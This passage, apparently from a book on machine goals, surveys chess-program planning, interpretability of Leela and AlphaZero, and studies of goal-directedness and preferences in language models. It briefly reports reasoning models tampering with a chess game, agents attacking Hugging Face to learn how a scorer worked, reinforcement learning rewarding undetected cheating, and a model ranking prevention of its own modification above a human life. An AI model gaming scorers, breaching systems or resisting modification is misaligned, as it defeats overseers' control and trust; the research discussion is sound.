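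Shah thought people might well build machines with goals because such machines would be useful, which is close to Branwen's view. His reply doesn't make the chess robot any safer for its owner, since Omohundro assumed from the start that the robot wants to win. But it does remove one reason to think that a Scientist AI must secretly be an agent. A predictor could give perfectly consistent odds on every question, including whether its owner will switch it off, without preferring one answer to another.

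## Do chess programs plan?

Omohundro's chess robot is imaginary, but researchers can examine real chess programs to see how they choose moves. They can also compare the programs with people, because psychologists have recorded what strong players think about at the board. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot did not find that grandmasters plan by looking much further ahead than everyone else, though he had expected to, and many people suppose that they do.

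### How people choose a move

Between 1938 and 1943 de Groot, then a student and an active tournament player, showed people positions from real games and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. Six grandmasters took part, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, along with four masters, two Dutch women's champions and ten weaker players, three of whom were psychologists. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978) is the second English edition of de Groot's dissertation on these sessions.

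He gave one of the positions to 19 people. White can win by trading a bishop for a knight, although the bishop looks like a strong attacking piece. The table gives averages for five grandmasters and five experts (strong club players). A half-move is a move by one side.

| | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Longest line examined, in half-moves | 6.8 | 6.6 |
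| Moves mentioned, for either side | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| De Groot's rating of the move chosen | 8.2 | 5.2 |

The grandmasters considered about as many moves as the experts and looked about as far ahead, but they chose much better moves. De Groot judged that four of the five grandmasters would almost certainly have won the game, while every expert missed the win. Many of the weaker players never mentioned the winning move, presumably because giving up a good bishop for a knight looked wrong. More calculation would not have helped them, since they were calculating the consequences of other moves.

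The players also kept returning to moves they had already considered. Nico Cortlever, one of the masters, had to defend a difficult endgame, and he considered the same rook move at all four stages of his thinking. He noticed it while looking the position over, tried it out briefly, examined it more thoroughly and finally tried to convince himself that it was right. De Groot called this progressive deepening. He noted that examining a move twice would be pointless unless the player wanted to know something different the second time. Someone looking for a flat may likewise visit the same one twice, first to see whether she likes it and then to check for damp.

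De Groot's players had less at stake than in a tournament, but the grandmasters still planned well. They seldom concentrated for more than five or ten minutes, and one of them, Paul Keres, remarked, "One is not so interested in a position that one has not developed oneself."

To find out how masters notice the right moves, de Groot showed four people 14 positions for a few seconds each and asked them to recall the pieces. Euwe and de Groot himself each scored 93 per cent, a strong club player scored 68 and a weaker one 51. Euwe said he saw pieces in groups, such as a king boxed in by its own men.

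In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. They showed each person positions with about 25 pieces for five seconds. The master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master's advantage came from recognising familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon called chunks. He remembered a handful of these instead of two dozen separate pieces.

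The sample was only three people, and Simon and the psychologist Fernand Gobet later found that skilled players had a slight advantage even on random boards. Later experiments also suggest that top players search faster than weaker ones. But the main result has held up, and it fits Dreyfus's claim that a skilled player sees what matters before working anything out. A human master seems to plan by recognising a few promising moves and testing them with a little search.

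### Two strategies for a machine

Alan Turing designed a chess program in 1947, before there was a computer to run it, and worked through its steps with pencil and paper, according to the Computer History Museum's *Early Theorists*. Two years later the mathematician Claude Shannon compared two ways of writing a chess program, which his *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) calls Type A and Type B.

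A Type A program examines every legal move to a fixed depth. Shannon thought such a program would be slow and play badly. A player usually has about 30 moves to choose from, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and three moves by each side give about a billion. A machine that took a millionth of a second over each would need more than 16 minutes per move to search only three moves ahead.

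A Type B program examines only the plausible moves. It follows captures, checks and other forcing moves until the position settles, and only then applies its evaluation function. Shannon preferred this strategy. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, de Groot's experiments helped inspire that preference.

De Groot had similar hopes. In a 1963 epilogue, he observed that the programs of the day played poorly. They used one goal, one rule for selecting moves, one rule for stopping and one evaluation function throughout, whereas a person revises all of these as the problem becomes clearer. He thought programs would improve fundamentally only if they could revise their goals in the same way.

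### What lies just beyond the search

Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who had been a subject in Chase and Simon's experiment, was working on chess programs in 1973 when he described a fault in any search that stops at a fixed depth. He called it the horizon effect, because the program treats whatever lies beyond the last move it searches as if it did not exist.

Suppose a program searches four half-moves ahead, and its bishop, worth 3 points, is trapped. If it makes an ordinary move, the opponent takes the bishop, and the search gives a score of −3. But the program can also offer a pawn in a way that threatens checkmate, so that the opponent must use a turn to take the pawn, and then do the same with a second pawn. After those four half-moves the bishop is still on the board, so the score is −2. The program chooses the line with the higher score and gives up the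 pawns. Then it loses the bishop anyway and is 5 points down.

The program did choose its move because of an expected future, but stopping the search where it did made the expectation wrong. A man who judges his finances only by this month's bank balance makes a similar mistake when he takes out a loan to pay the rent. Searching two half-moves further would prevent the error here, but the same kind of error could occur at the new limit. Shannon's suggestion of following forcing lines until they settle down helps more, though it doesn't cover slow threats.

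### A program that wrote down its plans

David Wilkins, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to build a program that reasoned explicitly about plans. In a 1980 article, he described PARADISE (short for "pattern recognition applied to directing search"), which used a large set of rules to recognise features of a position, such as a piece that cannot move without exposing something more valuable. When several features fitted together, it produced a plan and searched only far enough to check it.

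A plan could contain conditions. For example, the program might plan to move a knight and, if an enemy knight captured it, to put a rook where it attacked two pieces at once and then take whichever one stayed. The program used the plan to choose which moves to examine next, so it didn't have to analyse every new position from scratch. Its searches covered tens or hundreds of positions, about as many as a human master's, and had no fixed limit on depth. It found winning combinations up to 19 half-moves long.

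PARADISE comes closer than any other program in this section to what people usually mean by having a plan. Its plan was a separate object that a programmer could read to see what each move was supposed to achieve. But the program only handled sharp middle-game positions in which there was something to win by force. Someone would have had to write more rules for it to play the rest of the game.

### Why brute search won

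Type B programs were more popular until the 1970s, when Type A programs overtook them. This was partly because computers got faster and partly because of alpha-beta pruning, a way of skipping moves that can't affect the result.

The three-move tree from the first section shows how pruning works. Suppose the program has searched moves A and B and found that B guarantees +1. It turns to C and finds a reply that leads to −4. It can drop C without looking at the other reply, because the opponent can already hold C's value to −4 or less. The program plays B, as it would have after a full search.

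In a large tree this saves an enormous amount of work. With 30 moves at each turn and six half-moves, a full search has to evaluate 30⁶ positions, or 729 million. If the program always happens to examine the best moves first, it needs only

30³ + 30³ − 1 = 53,999

Real programs have to guess which moves are best, so they save less than this, but they can still look much further ahead in the same time.

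Leaving out implausible moves is riskier. Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy* says that recognising them proved difficult and error-prone. A rule to keep good bishops would usually be sensible, but in de Groot's test position it would make a program reject the winning move, as the weaker players did. A program that examines every move avoids this mistake within the depth it searches. It also gets stronger when run on a faster computer, whereas PARADISE needed a person to write more rules.

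De Groot was therefore wrong about how programs would improve, at least in playing strength, though he may have been right about how people think. Modern programs also use a good deal of the Type B approach, since they examine some moves much more deeply than others.

### Deep Blue's two strange moves

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. In a three-minute turn it could examine about 36 billion, or roughly a billion for every move that a grandmaster mentioned in de Groot's test. When it played Kasparov in New York in May 1997, people watched for signs that this calculation amounted to thought, and two of its moves seemed to be such signs.

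Kasparov won the first game. Near the end, in a losing position, Deep Blue moved a rook for no obvious purpose. According to the writer Nate Silver, Kasparov and his assistant worked out that the natural alternative would have led to checkmate about twenty moves later, and concluded that the machine must have seen this. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later told Silver that because of a bug, the program had failed to select a move and had played one at random.

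In the second game, Deep Blue could have sent its queen forward to win pawns, which is what Kasparov expected of a computer. Instead it made a quiet bishop move that left him with no counterplay. He found this so human that he suspected a person had intervened, and he asked IBM for the machine's records. He resigned in a position that analysts soon decided he could probably have drawn. Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½.

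In the first game Kasparov took the intentional stance towards a random move and found a deep purpose in it. Anyone who knew about the bug would have explained the move better from the design stance. A clever person can find a reason for almost any single move, which is why Dennett asks for many successful predictions before he calls something an intentional system.

The bishop move in the second game is different because Deep Blue chose it by comparing possible futures. It scored the positions after the bishop move higher than those after the queen move, though no part of it held the thought "leave him no counterplay". A spectator who said that Deep Blue wanted to restrict Kasparov's pieces would still have described the result correctly, and could have used that description to predict its next few moves.

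After an earlier match in 1996, Kasparov wrote that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table. By 2010 he had changed his mind and compared Deep Blue's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock. The comparison is apt if it means that the machine didn't care about the result, but it is less fair as a description of how the machine played. Deep Blue chose each move by working out how Kasparov might respond, whereas an alarm clock rings at the set time even if its owner is already up.

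### AlphaZero's judgement

AlphaZero learnt chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero had played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the strongest conventional program, winning 155 and losing six. It searched about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched about 60 million.

AlphaZero could manage with a thousandth of the search because its network chose where to look. For any position the network gives two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, and the value output estimates who will win. The search then visits one position after another, and at each step it follows the move a with the highest

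Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, P(a) is the probability the policy gives that move, N(a) is the number of visits to it, and N is the total number of visits to all the moves. The constant c controls how much the search favours moves it has hardly tried. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, 80 to a natural move and 20 to a sacrifice. The natural move has a probability of 0.6 and an average value of 0.50. The sacrifice has a probability of 0.1 and an average value of 0.55.

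Natural move: 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81 ≈ 0.57

Sacrifice: 0.55 + 0.1 × 10/21 ≈ 0.60

The next visit goes to the sacrifice. If it keeps turning out well, it will overtake the natural move, even though the policy gave it a low probability. De Groot's masters worked in a fairly similar way, with recognition suggesting moves and search correcting the first impression. The search also trains the network's policy to match the visit counts, so moves that once took a long search to find start with a high probability.

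AlphaZero became known for its sacrifices. A conventional program gives up a piece if its search finds that it will win something back. AlphaZero would give up a pawn or more for an advantage that might take dozens of moves to matter, such as an enemy bishop with nowhere useful to go, and no search reaches that far. Its value output, trained on millions of games, rated such positions highly because they tend to end in a win. So AlphaZero chose these moves for their expected result, without a complete sequence of moves leading to it. A woman who takes a lower-paid job because people who start there tend to do well is planning in a similar way.

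Two groups have looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and his colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used simple statistical models to recover many such concepts from the network's internal numbers. These included material advantage and king safety, although nobody had taught the network either one. Many of the concepts appeared over a fairly short period early in training. The results show that the network contained this information, but not that AlphaZero used it to choose moves.

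In 2025 Lisa Schut and her colleagues published a search of AlphaZero for chess ideas that people didn't already have. For some of these ideas, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had examined and rejected, and looked for a pattern in the network that separated them. They showed examples to four leading grandmasters, who afterwards did better on new positions of the same kind. Four is a very small sample, but the result suggests that some of what guides AlphaZero's play makes sense to a person as a strategy.

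### Grandmaster chess without search

Removing the search gives a harder test of whether a chess program plans. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network on ten million games in which Stockfish had scored every legal move. The network learnt to predict these scores from the position alone. It scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score, without examining any replies. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against human opponents in fast games on the website Lichess.

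*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes this approach as distilling a search algorithm into a network. On this description, Stockfish did the planning when it looked ahead during training, and the network learnt to give similar answers without repeating that work. In the same way, a commuter who once compared every route to her office now takes the best one without thinking about the others.

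The network had a weakness that fits this explanation. In completely won positions, it often gave several moves the highest possible score, and because it stored no plan between moves, it could switch from one winning idea to another without finishing the game. The researchers had to let Stockfish take over in some of these positions. A weak human player who stuck to pushing one pawn to the far end of the board would have won them.

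But nobody can tell from the outside whether such a network looks ahead. It has many layers, and it could in principle work out a few future moves in a single calculation. Finding out whether it does requires experiments on what happens between the layers.

### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did such experiments on Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. They studied only its policy network, which reaches a rating of over 2600 on Lichess without search. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, 24 components called attention heads pass information between squares.

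The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that only recognised patterns might choose the knight move because such sacrifices often work. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move to h4 internally before the knight moves, and its choice of the knight move should depend on that representation.

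To test this, the researchers made a slightly altered copy of each position, such as by adding or removing a piece, so that the network no longer rated the original solution best. They ran the network on both versions. Then they copied the numbers for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run and let it finish. If the network now gave the right move a lower probability, that square must have held information the network needed.

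They measured confidence in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the right move. When they replaced the numbers at layer 10 for the square where the player's next piece would land (h4 in the example), the log odds fell by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50 per cent to 13. They also replaced the numbers for other squares. Leaving out the first move's landing square and the altered square itself, even the most influential of these in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take the same move from 50 per cent to about 37.

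A second experiment examined an attention head in layer 12 that often carried information from the landing square of the later move to that of the first move, which is the direction a planner would need. Jenner and colleagues set this connection to zero and left the other 1.5 million or so unchanged. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 to 18 per cent. Cutting all the other connections in the same head had much less effect.

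Other heads link squares according to how a particular piece moves, such as squares a knight's jump apart or squares along the lines of a rook or bishop. In puzzles that continued beyond the player's second move, the researchers blocked these heads from carrying information about what the piece would do after landing. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles. Blocking heads for the wrong kind of piece made little difference.

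Finally, they trained a probe, a small program for reading information from a network's internal numbers. It predicted where the player's second move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random numbers. The probe alone would show only that the information was present. The other experiments changed the network's choice, so they show that it was using what it represented about the future.

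The researchers chose hard puzzles in which looking ahead was likely to help, which favoured this result. They did not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and could not describe the whole procedure.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer puzzles. Cruz found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh half-move, which is the player's own fourth move. The probe was much less accurate there, though still better than on a random network, and he thinks the seventh half-move is near the limit. He also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines of play. Disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it represents alternative lines.

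The network looks ahead more in some positions than in others. The attention head in layer 12 has a strong effect when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, as in the knight sacrifice, but no single head does when all the moves land on different squares. The network seems to have learnt several methods that suit particular kinds of position, whereas a classical program searches every position by the same procedure.

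### When the network drops the right move

Leela's policy network may find the right move and still play another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) checked which move the network would have played if its calculation had stopped after each layer. The moves improved overall from layer to layer, but the solution to a puzzle sometimes appeared in a middle layer and was gone by the end. They collected 8,648 such puzzles. Nearly half ended in checkmate, and in about half of those the player needed only two moves.

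Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's experiments on these puzzles and got similar results, although the effects were somewhat smaller. The network still represented the later moves of the solution, and these representations still made the solution more likely. But the last layers favoured safe moves. About 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. When they adjusted the network to weaken this tendency, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

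A habit of playing safe makes sense for a policy, since most sacrifices lose. The full program can correct this habit through search, as in the example of the search formula, where a sacrifice with a low probability gained visits because it turned out well. Without that search, the network resembles a driver who knows the motorway is closed and plans a different route, but takes his usual exit out of habit.

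To support a claim that a network plans, one has to find future moves represented inside it, show that they influence its output, and know how often they decide it. In Leela, they decide it in many difficult positions but not in many others. Sandmann and colleagues cite research from 2025 and 2026 that found planning in networks trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse.

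### A plan for each move

Deep Blue and AlphaZero plan by Carlsmith's definition. In some positions, Leela's policy network does something similar within a single calculation. The network trained on Stockfish's scores may do so too, since it resembles Leela's in design and strength, but we can't tell from its moves alone.

None of these programs has to keep a plan from one move to the next. Deep Blue chose each move by searching again from the current position, even when it might have seemed to be spending twenty moves preparing an attack. If the reasons for the attack disappeared, it would drop the attack at once. People keep their plans partly because they can't think everything through again at every step, and partly because they have made a promise or become attached to the goal. A machine that examines 200 million positions a second has little need to save thinking by keeping a plan,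 and nothing in its search corresponds to a promise or an attachment.

So chess doesn't support the claim that planning separates people from computers, though it does show a narrower difference in method. Human masters rely more on recognition and less on search than Deep Blue did, and AlphaZero falls between the two.

How well a chess program plays doesn't show whether it has goals of its own. AlphaZero learned for itself which positions were good, but its developers decided that a win would count as +1 and a loss as −1. They could have swapped these values before training, just as programmers can reverse the signs in a classical program.

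Leela's dropped solutions make it even harder to say what the network wants. In 97 per cent of them, its value output gave a better chance of winning after the sacrifice than after the safe move its policy chose. If a person did this, we would say she knew the sacrifice was better and lost her nerve, and we could ask her about it afterwards. The network has two outputs that conflict, and the experiments give no reason to call either of them its real wish.

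## Do more capable AI systems come to pursue goals?

A chess network makes only one kind of decision, but a language model can write a letter, repair a program or plan a holiday, so there is much more behaviour from which to judge whether it has goals. Language models have also become far more capable within a few years, so researchers can study whether they come to pursue goals as they become more capable. That depends partly on how companies train them.

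### Two stages of training

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word. Its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a sentence begins "She put the kettle on and made a cup of", and the next word is "tea". A model that gave "tea" a probability of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.22, and one that gave it 0.1 gets 2.30. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower this penalty over an enormous amount of text.

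Training a model to predict existing text does not set it a goal in the world, and in that respect the model resembles Bengio's Scientist AI. Its predictions can't change what comes next, because the text is already written. But the people who wrote the text had goals. To predict a homesick sailor's letter, it helps to represent what the sailor wants, and a model that does so can continue the letter as he would. A model can therefore imitate a person pursuing goals before anyone has given it a goal.

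In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program or a person scores the results. Suppose a model tries 100 times to repair a faulty program, and 20 attempts pass the tests. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average score is 0.2. A common method weights each attempt by its score minus the average, so a successful attempt gets +0.8 and a failed one gets −0.2. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely.

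This stage does reward reaching a goal. It strengthens whatever helped, such as checking the work or trying a second approach, and it will also strengthen cheating if the tests don't catch it. But it doesn't determine which goal the trained model pursues. One model might pass the tests because it tries to do what the user wants, and another because it tries to pass tests. Both would get the same reward, and they would behave differently only where the two aims conflict.

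### How fully models use their abilities

A pupil who can do long division may still guess in a test because working out the answer is dull. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, looked for something similar in language models. They measured how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal that someone has given it. Measures based on performance alone, such as the score in bits, give a clumsy player who tries hard less credit than a skilled one who doesn't. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare a model with itself:

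goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model had three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could ask for measurements of their heights, but these were typically off by 10 per cent, so it had to repeat them and take an average. For an 8-centimetre block, one measurement is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, and the average of 16 by 0.2.

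Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model can measure well enough to average 17.3 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.5. Its score is then

(16.5 − 15) / (17.3 − 15) ≈ 0.65

To estimate what each model could do, the researchers tested it on the parts of the task separately. They asked it to measure a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully during the whole task.

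In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes it only had to name the arrangement, and sometimes it had to build the towers while the simulation replaced a fifth of its moves with random ones and occasionally showed it an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. No model appeared to use its abilities fully in the tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured each block fewer times when it had to build a tower than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each one once. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when encouraged to "really go for it", but they were still not as good as it could have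 built.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. But goal-directedness did not depend on ability alone. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when told exactly what to build, but it did no better than the other models when it had to choose the arrangement first.

Everitt and colleagues note that they measured only the goal in the instructions. Developers may have trained a model to finish quickly, in which case skipping measurements would serve that other goal. A newer test also had mixed results. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that goal-like cues distracted an agent even when they were irrelevant to its task, but that the agent coped well with changes that left the difficulty the same.

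### Longer tasks and unwanted methods

Models can now complete much longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with an estimate of at least 16 hours.

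METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In March 2026 it corrected the values for recent models downward by up to 20 per cent, and it does not consider the figures it published in June robust. By definition, a model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length.

Even so, a model that can do a day's work is very probably planning rather than acting by reflex, though the goal is still the user's. Moving a firm's records to new software, for example, requires deciding what to do first, noticing when a step has failed and going back.

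A chess engine searches only legal moves, so however strong it becomes, it can't look for another way to win. Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, reported in 2025 that some reasoning models tampered with the game when told to beat a strong chess engine. Their behavior recalls Omohundro's chess robot, although the models got their target from an instruction and nothing suggests that they cared about chess.

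In a more serious case, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, not to steal answers.

"Motive" here means the aim that best explains what the agents did. A burglar who wants the exam answers and one who wants the marking scheme will search different drawers, so an investigator can tell them apart without knowing what either feels. List points out that economists and historians also explain what people do by treating them as agents with goals. By his criterion, the agents may really have had a motive, but Searle would say they had none unless they were conscious.

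The aim that METR describes is also only a means, because knowing how a scorer works helps a system score well, and reinforcement learning rewards scoring well. A salesman told to bring in more orders may forge some, pursuing his boss's target by a method the boss would have forbidden. The attack likewise suggests unwanted planning, but it is weak evidence that the agents had ends of their own.

### Do models prefer some outcomes?

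To look for ends that no user has assigned, researchers can ask a model to choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and counted how often it picked each. Then they fitted a formula to the counts:

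P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ is the average value of an outcome for the model, σ is how much that value varies, and Φ is the function that turns the gap into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both σs are 1, the gap is about 0.71, and the model should pick x about 76 per cent of the time.

The formula can't describe circular preferences, like those of the stamp collector whom a dealer can exploit. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three options, and the formula fitted better as models became more capable. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

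Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers worked this out from fitted curves, in which the value of saving N lives is a·ln N + b. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is

N(US) / N(Japan) = exp( (b(Japan) − b(US)) / a )

If the two bs differ by 2.3 times a, the rate is ten to one. Halving that difference lowers the rate to about three to one, so a modest change in the model's choices can greatly alter the headline number.

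Later studies question how fixed these preferences are. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, and with no writing task. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, but about 61 per cent changed rank significantly between at least two of the settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification to an AI above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when it had no writing task.

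In a related test in which one model compared countries, changing the setting made a significant difference in 37 per cent of the comparisons, and paraphrasing the question did so in 10 per cent. This doesn't prove that models have no values, since people also express different views in a job interview and in a pub. A model may keep the same preferences but change its guess about what the user wants to read. Trhlik and colleagues left that possibility for later research.

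In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) varied the outcomes themselves. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives. If a model chooses a treatment that cures ten patients over a new library, it should not switch to the library when the treatment cures twenty. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a more attractive version never did worse than a less attractive one.

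| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was less consistent than the middle one, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. All three models were more consistent when they had time to reason. The test is strict, because one stray answer in 20 trials can make a whole series of seven versions fail. However, the inconsistencies seem to be more than stray answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that they remain when the prompt and the order of the options stay the same, and that random variation around a single ranking doesn't explain them.

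Models seem to share some values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) surveyed 106 models and found that they converge on a narrow, idealised core of values, which it attributes to companies training models to be stable and controllable. Mazeika and colleagues suspected that models have similar values because they learn from overlapping text. If it doesn't matter where a motive comes from, as Searle holds for people, neither origin would stop the values from being a model's own.

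### Do the preferences motivate anything?

Someone who cares about an outcome will usually act to bring it about, as well as choosing it when asked. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models also act on their preferences. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models and also found consistent rankings. These rankings correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the choices set aside for checking.

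They then asked the same models for essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. The instructions said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, such as saving a number of lives in a particular country. The model ranked this outcome high in one version and low in the other. A panel of other models compared the two pieces of work without being told which was which.

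| What the researchers compared | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to do well against no appeal | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. The third shows that a consequence can affect the work, but the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid.

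A conscientious translator might also do equally good work whichever charity got the prize. But if she would give up ten lives in one country to save one in another, we'd expect her to try harder when that one life depended on her work. The models' rankings show which outcome they pick when forced to choose, but so far there is little sign that they care about it in any stronger sense. Most of the seven models were not the largest of their time, so a more capable one might behave differently.

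### Agents with nothing to do

In all these experiments, the model was given a task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, instead told language models, "You have no external task and can do what you want." He ran six leading models three times each, for ten cycles a run. In each cycle, the model could save notes and send messages to a human operator, who could answer but not start a conversation. When the model finished, software restarted it with its earlier messages and thoughts.

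All 18 runs produced organised activity. In seven, the agents set themselves projects. One agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, studied how ants mark their trails, devised a method in which a second kind of mark warns others away, and wrote a program to test it, although it could not run the program. Four agents experimented on themselves, and one of them wrongly predicted its own first action in the next cycle. The remaining seven wrote philosophy about their own nature.

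GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all three of its runs. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. Szeider thinks these patterns probably reflect the models' training.

Some agents reported curiosity or a sense of accomplishment, but such reports are poor evidence of drive. When Szeider asked the models to rate, from 1 to 10, how much experience the agents had, the same agent could get anything from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it.

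Much of what looks like drive in this experiment came from the loop, which restarted the model after every answer. Without it, the models would have done nothing after the first cycle. The instructions also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. Suppose the retired man's daughter rang him every ten minutes to say that he could do whatever he liked, and he took up watercolours. He would have chosen to paint, but only after her repeated prompting. The models likewise chose what to do, and some chose so consistently that they seem to have leanings.

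One could reply, in the spirit of Kurzweil's answer to Searle, that the loop is part of the agent. People also depend on brain processes that keep them awake and restless, and nobody calls those an outside prompt. If the model, its memory and the loop count as one system, that system does keep acting by itself once someone switches it on. But its drive comes from a few lines of code that work equally well with a weak model, so greater capability doesn't produce this kind of drive.

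A better experiment would tell the agents that they could stop for good and that nobody expected anything of them. If some models continued their projects and others stopped, the difference would come from the models, since all of them would run in the same loop. Engineers could also put an idle upload in such a loop. It might then keep busy, but they would have to turn the loop off to learn whether it had recovered its drive.

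## What happens to people who lose their drive

Some people with brain damage are much like an idle upload in a loop. They do what others ask of them, often very well, but stop soon after the requests end. Strokes, poisons and tumours sometimes cause this condition. Since nobody could ethically cause it on purpose, these patients are the nearest thing to a natural test of Szabo's prediction that a mind could lose its motives but keep its intellect.

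### People who act only when asked

In 1968 a wasp sting left a healthy young man with a severe brain illness. The Paris neurologist Dominique Laplane and his team described him in *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981). His intellect was almost normal, but apart from some compulsive habits his mind seemed empty. Schmidt, Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues add in *Disconnecting force from money* (2008) that he would lie awake in bed for hours, asking no questions and taking no interest in anybody. He could still play high-level bridge when someone got him started.

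*Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) describes the condition of that name, in which patients hardly act or think unprompted but respond normally to a prompt from outside. Between prompts, they typically feel that their mind is empty.

The damage is in the basal ganglia, groups of cells deep in the brain that help to start actions, and it can be very small. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) reported three patients with normal intellectual abilities and few or no problems with movement. Scans showed damage on both sides of the brain, mainly in a part called the globus pallidus. Other patients have damage in the striatum, which sends signals to the globus pallidus.

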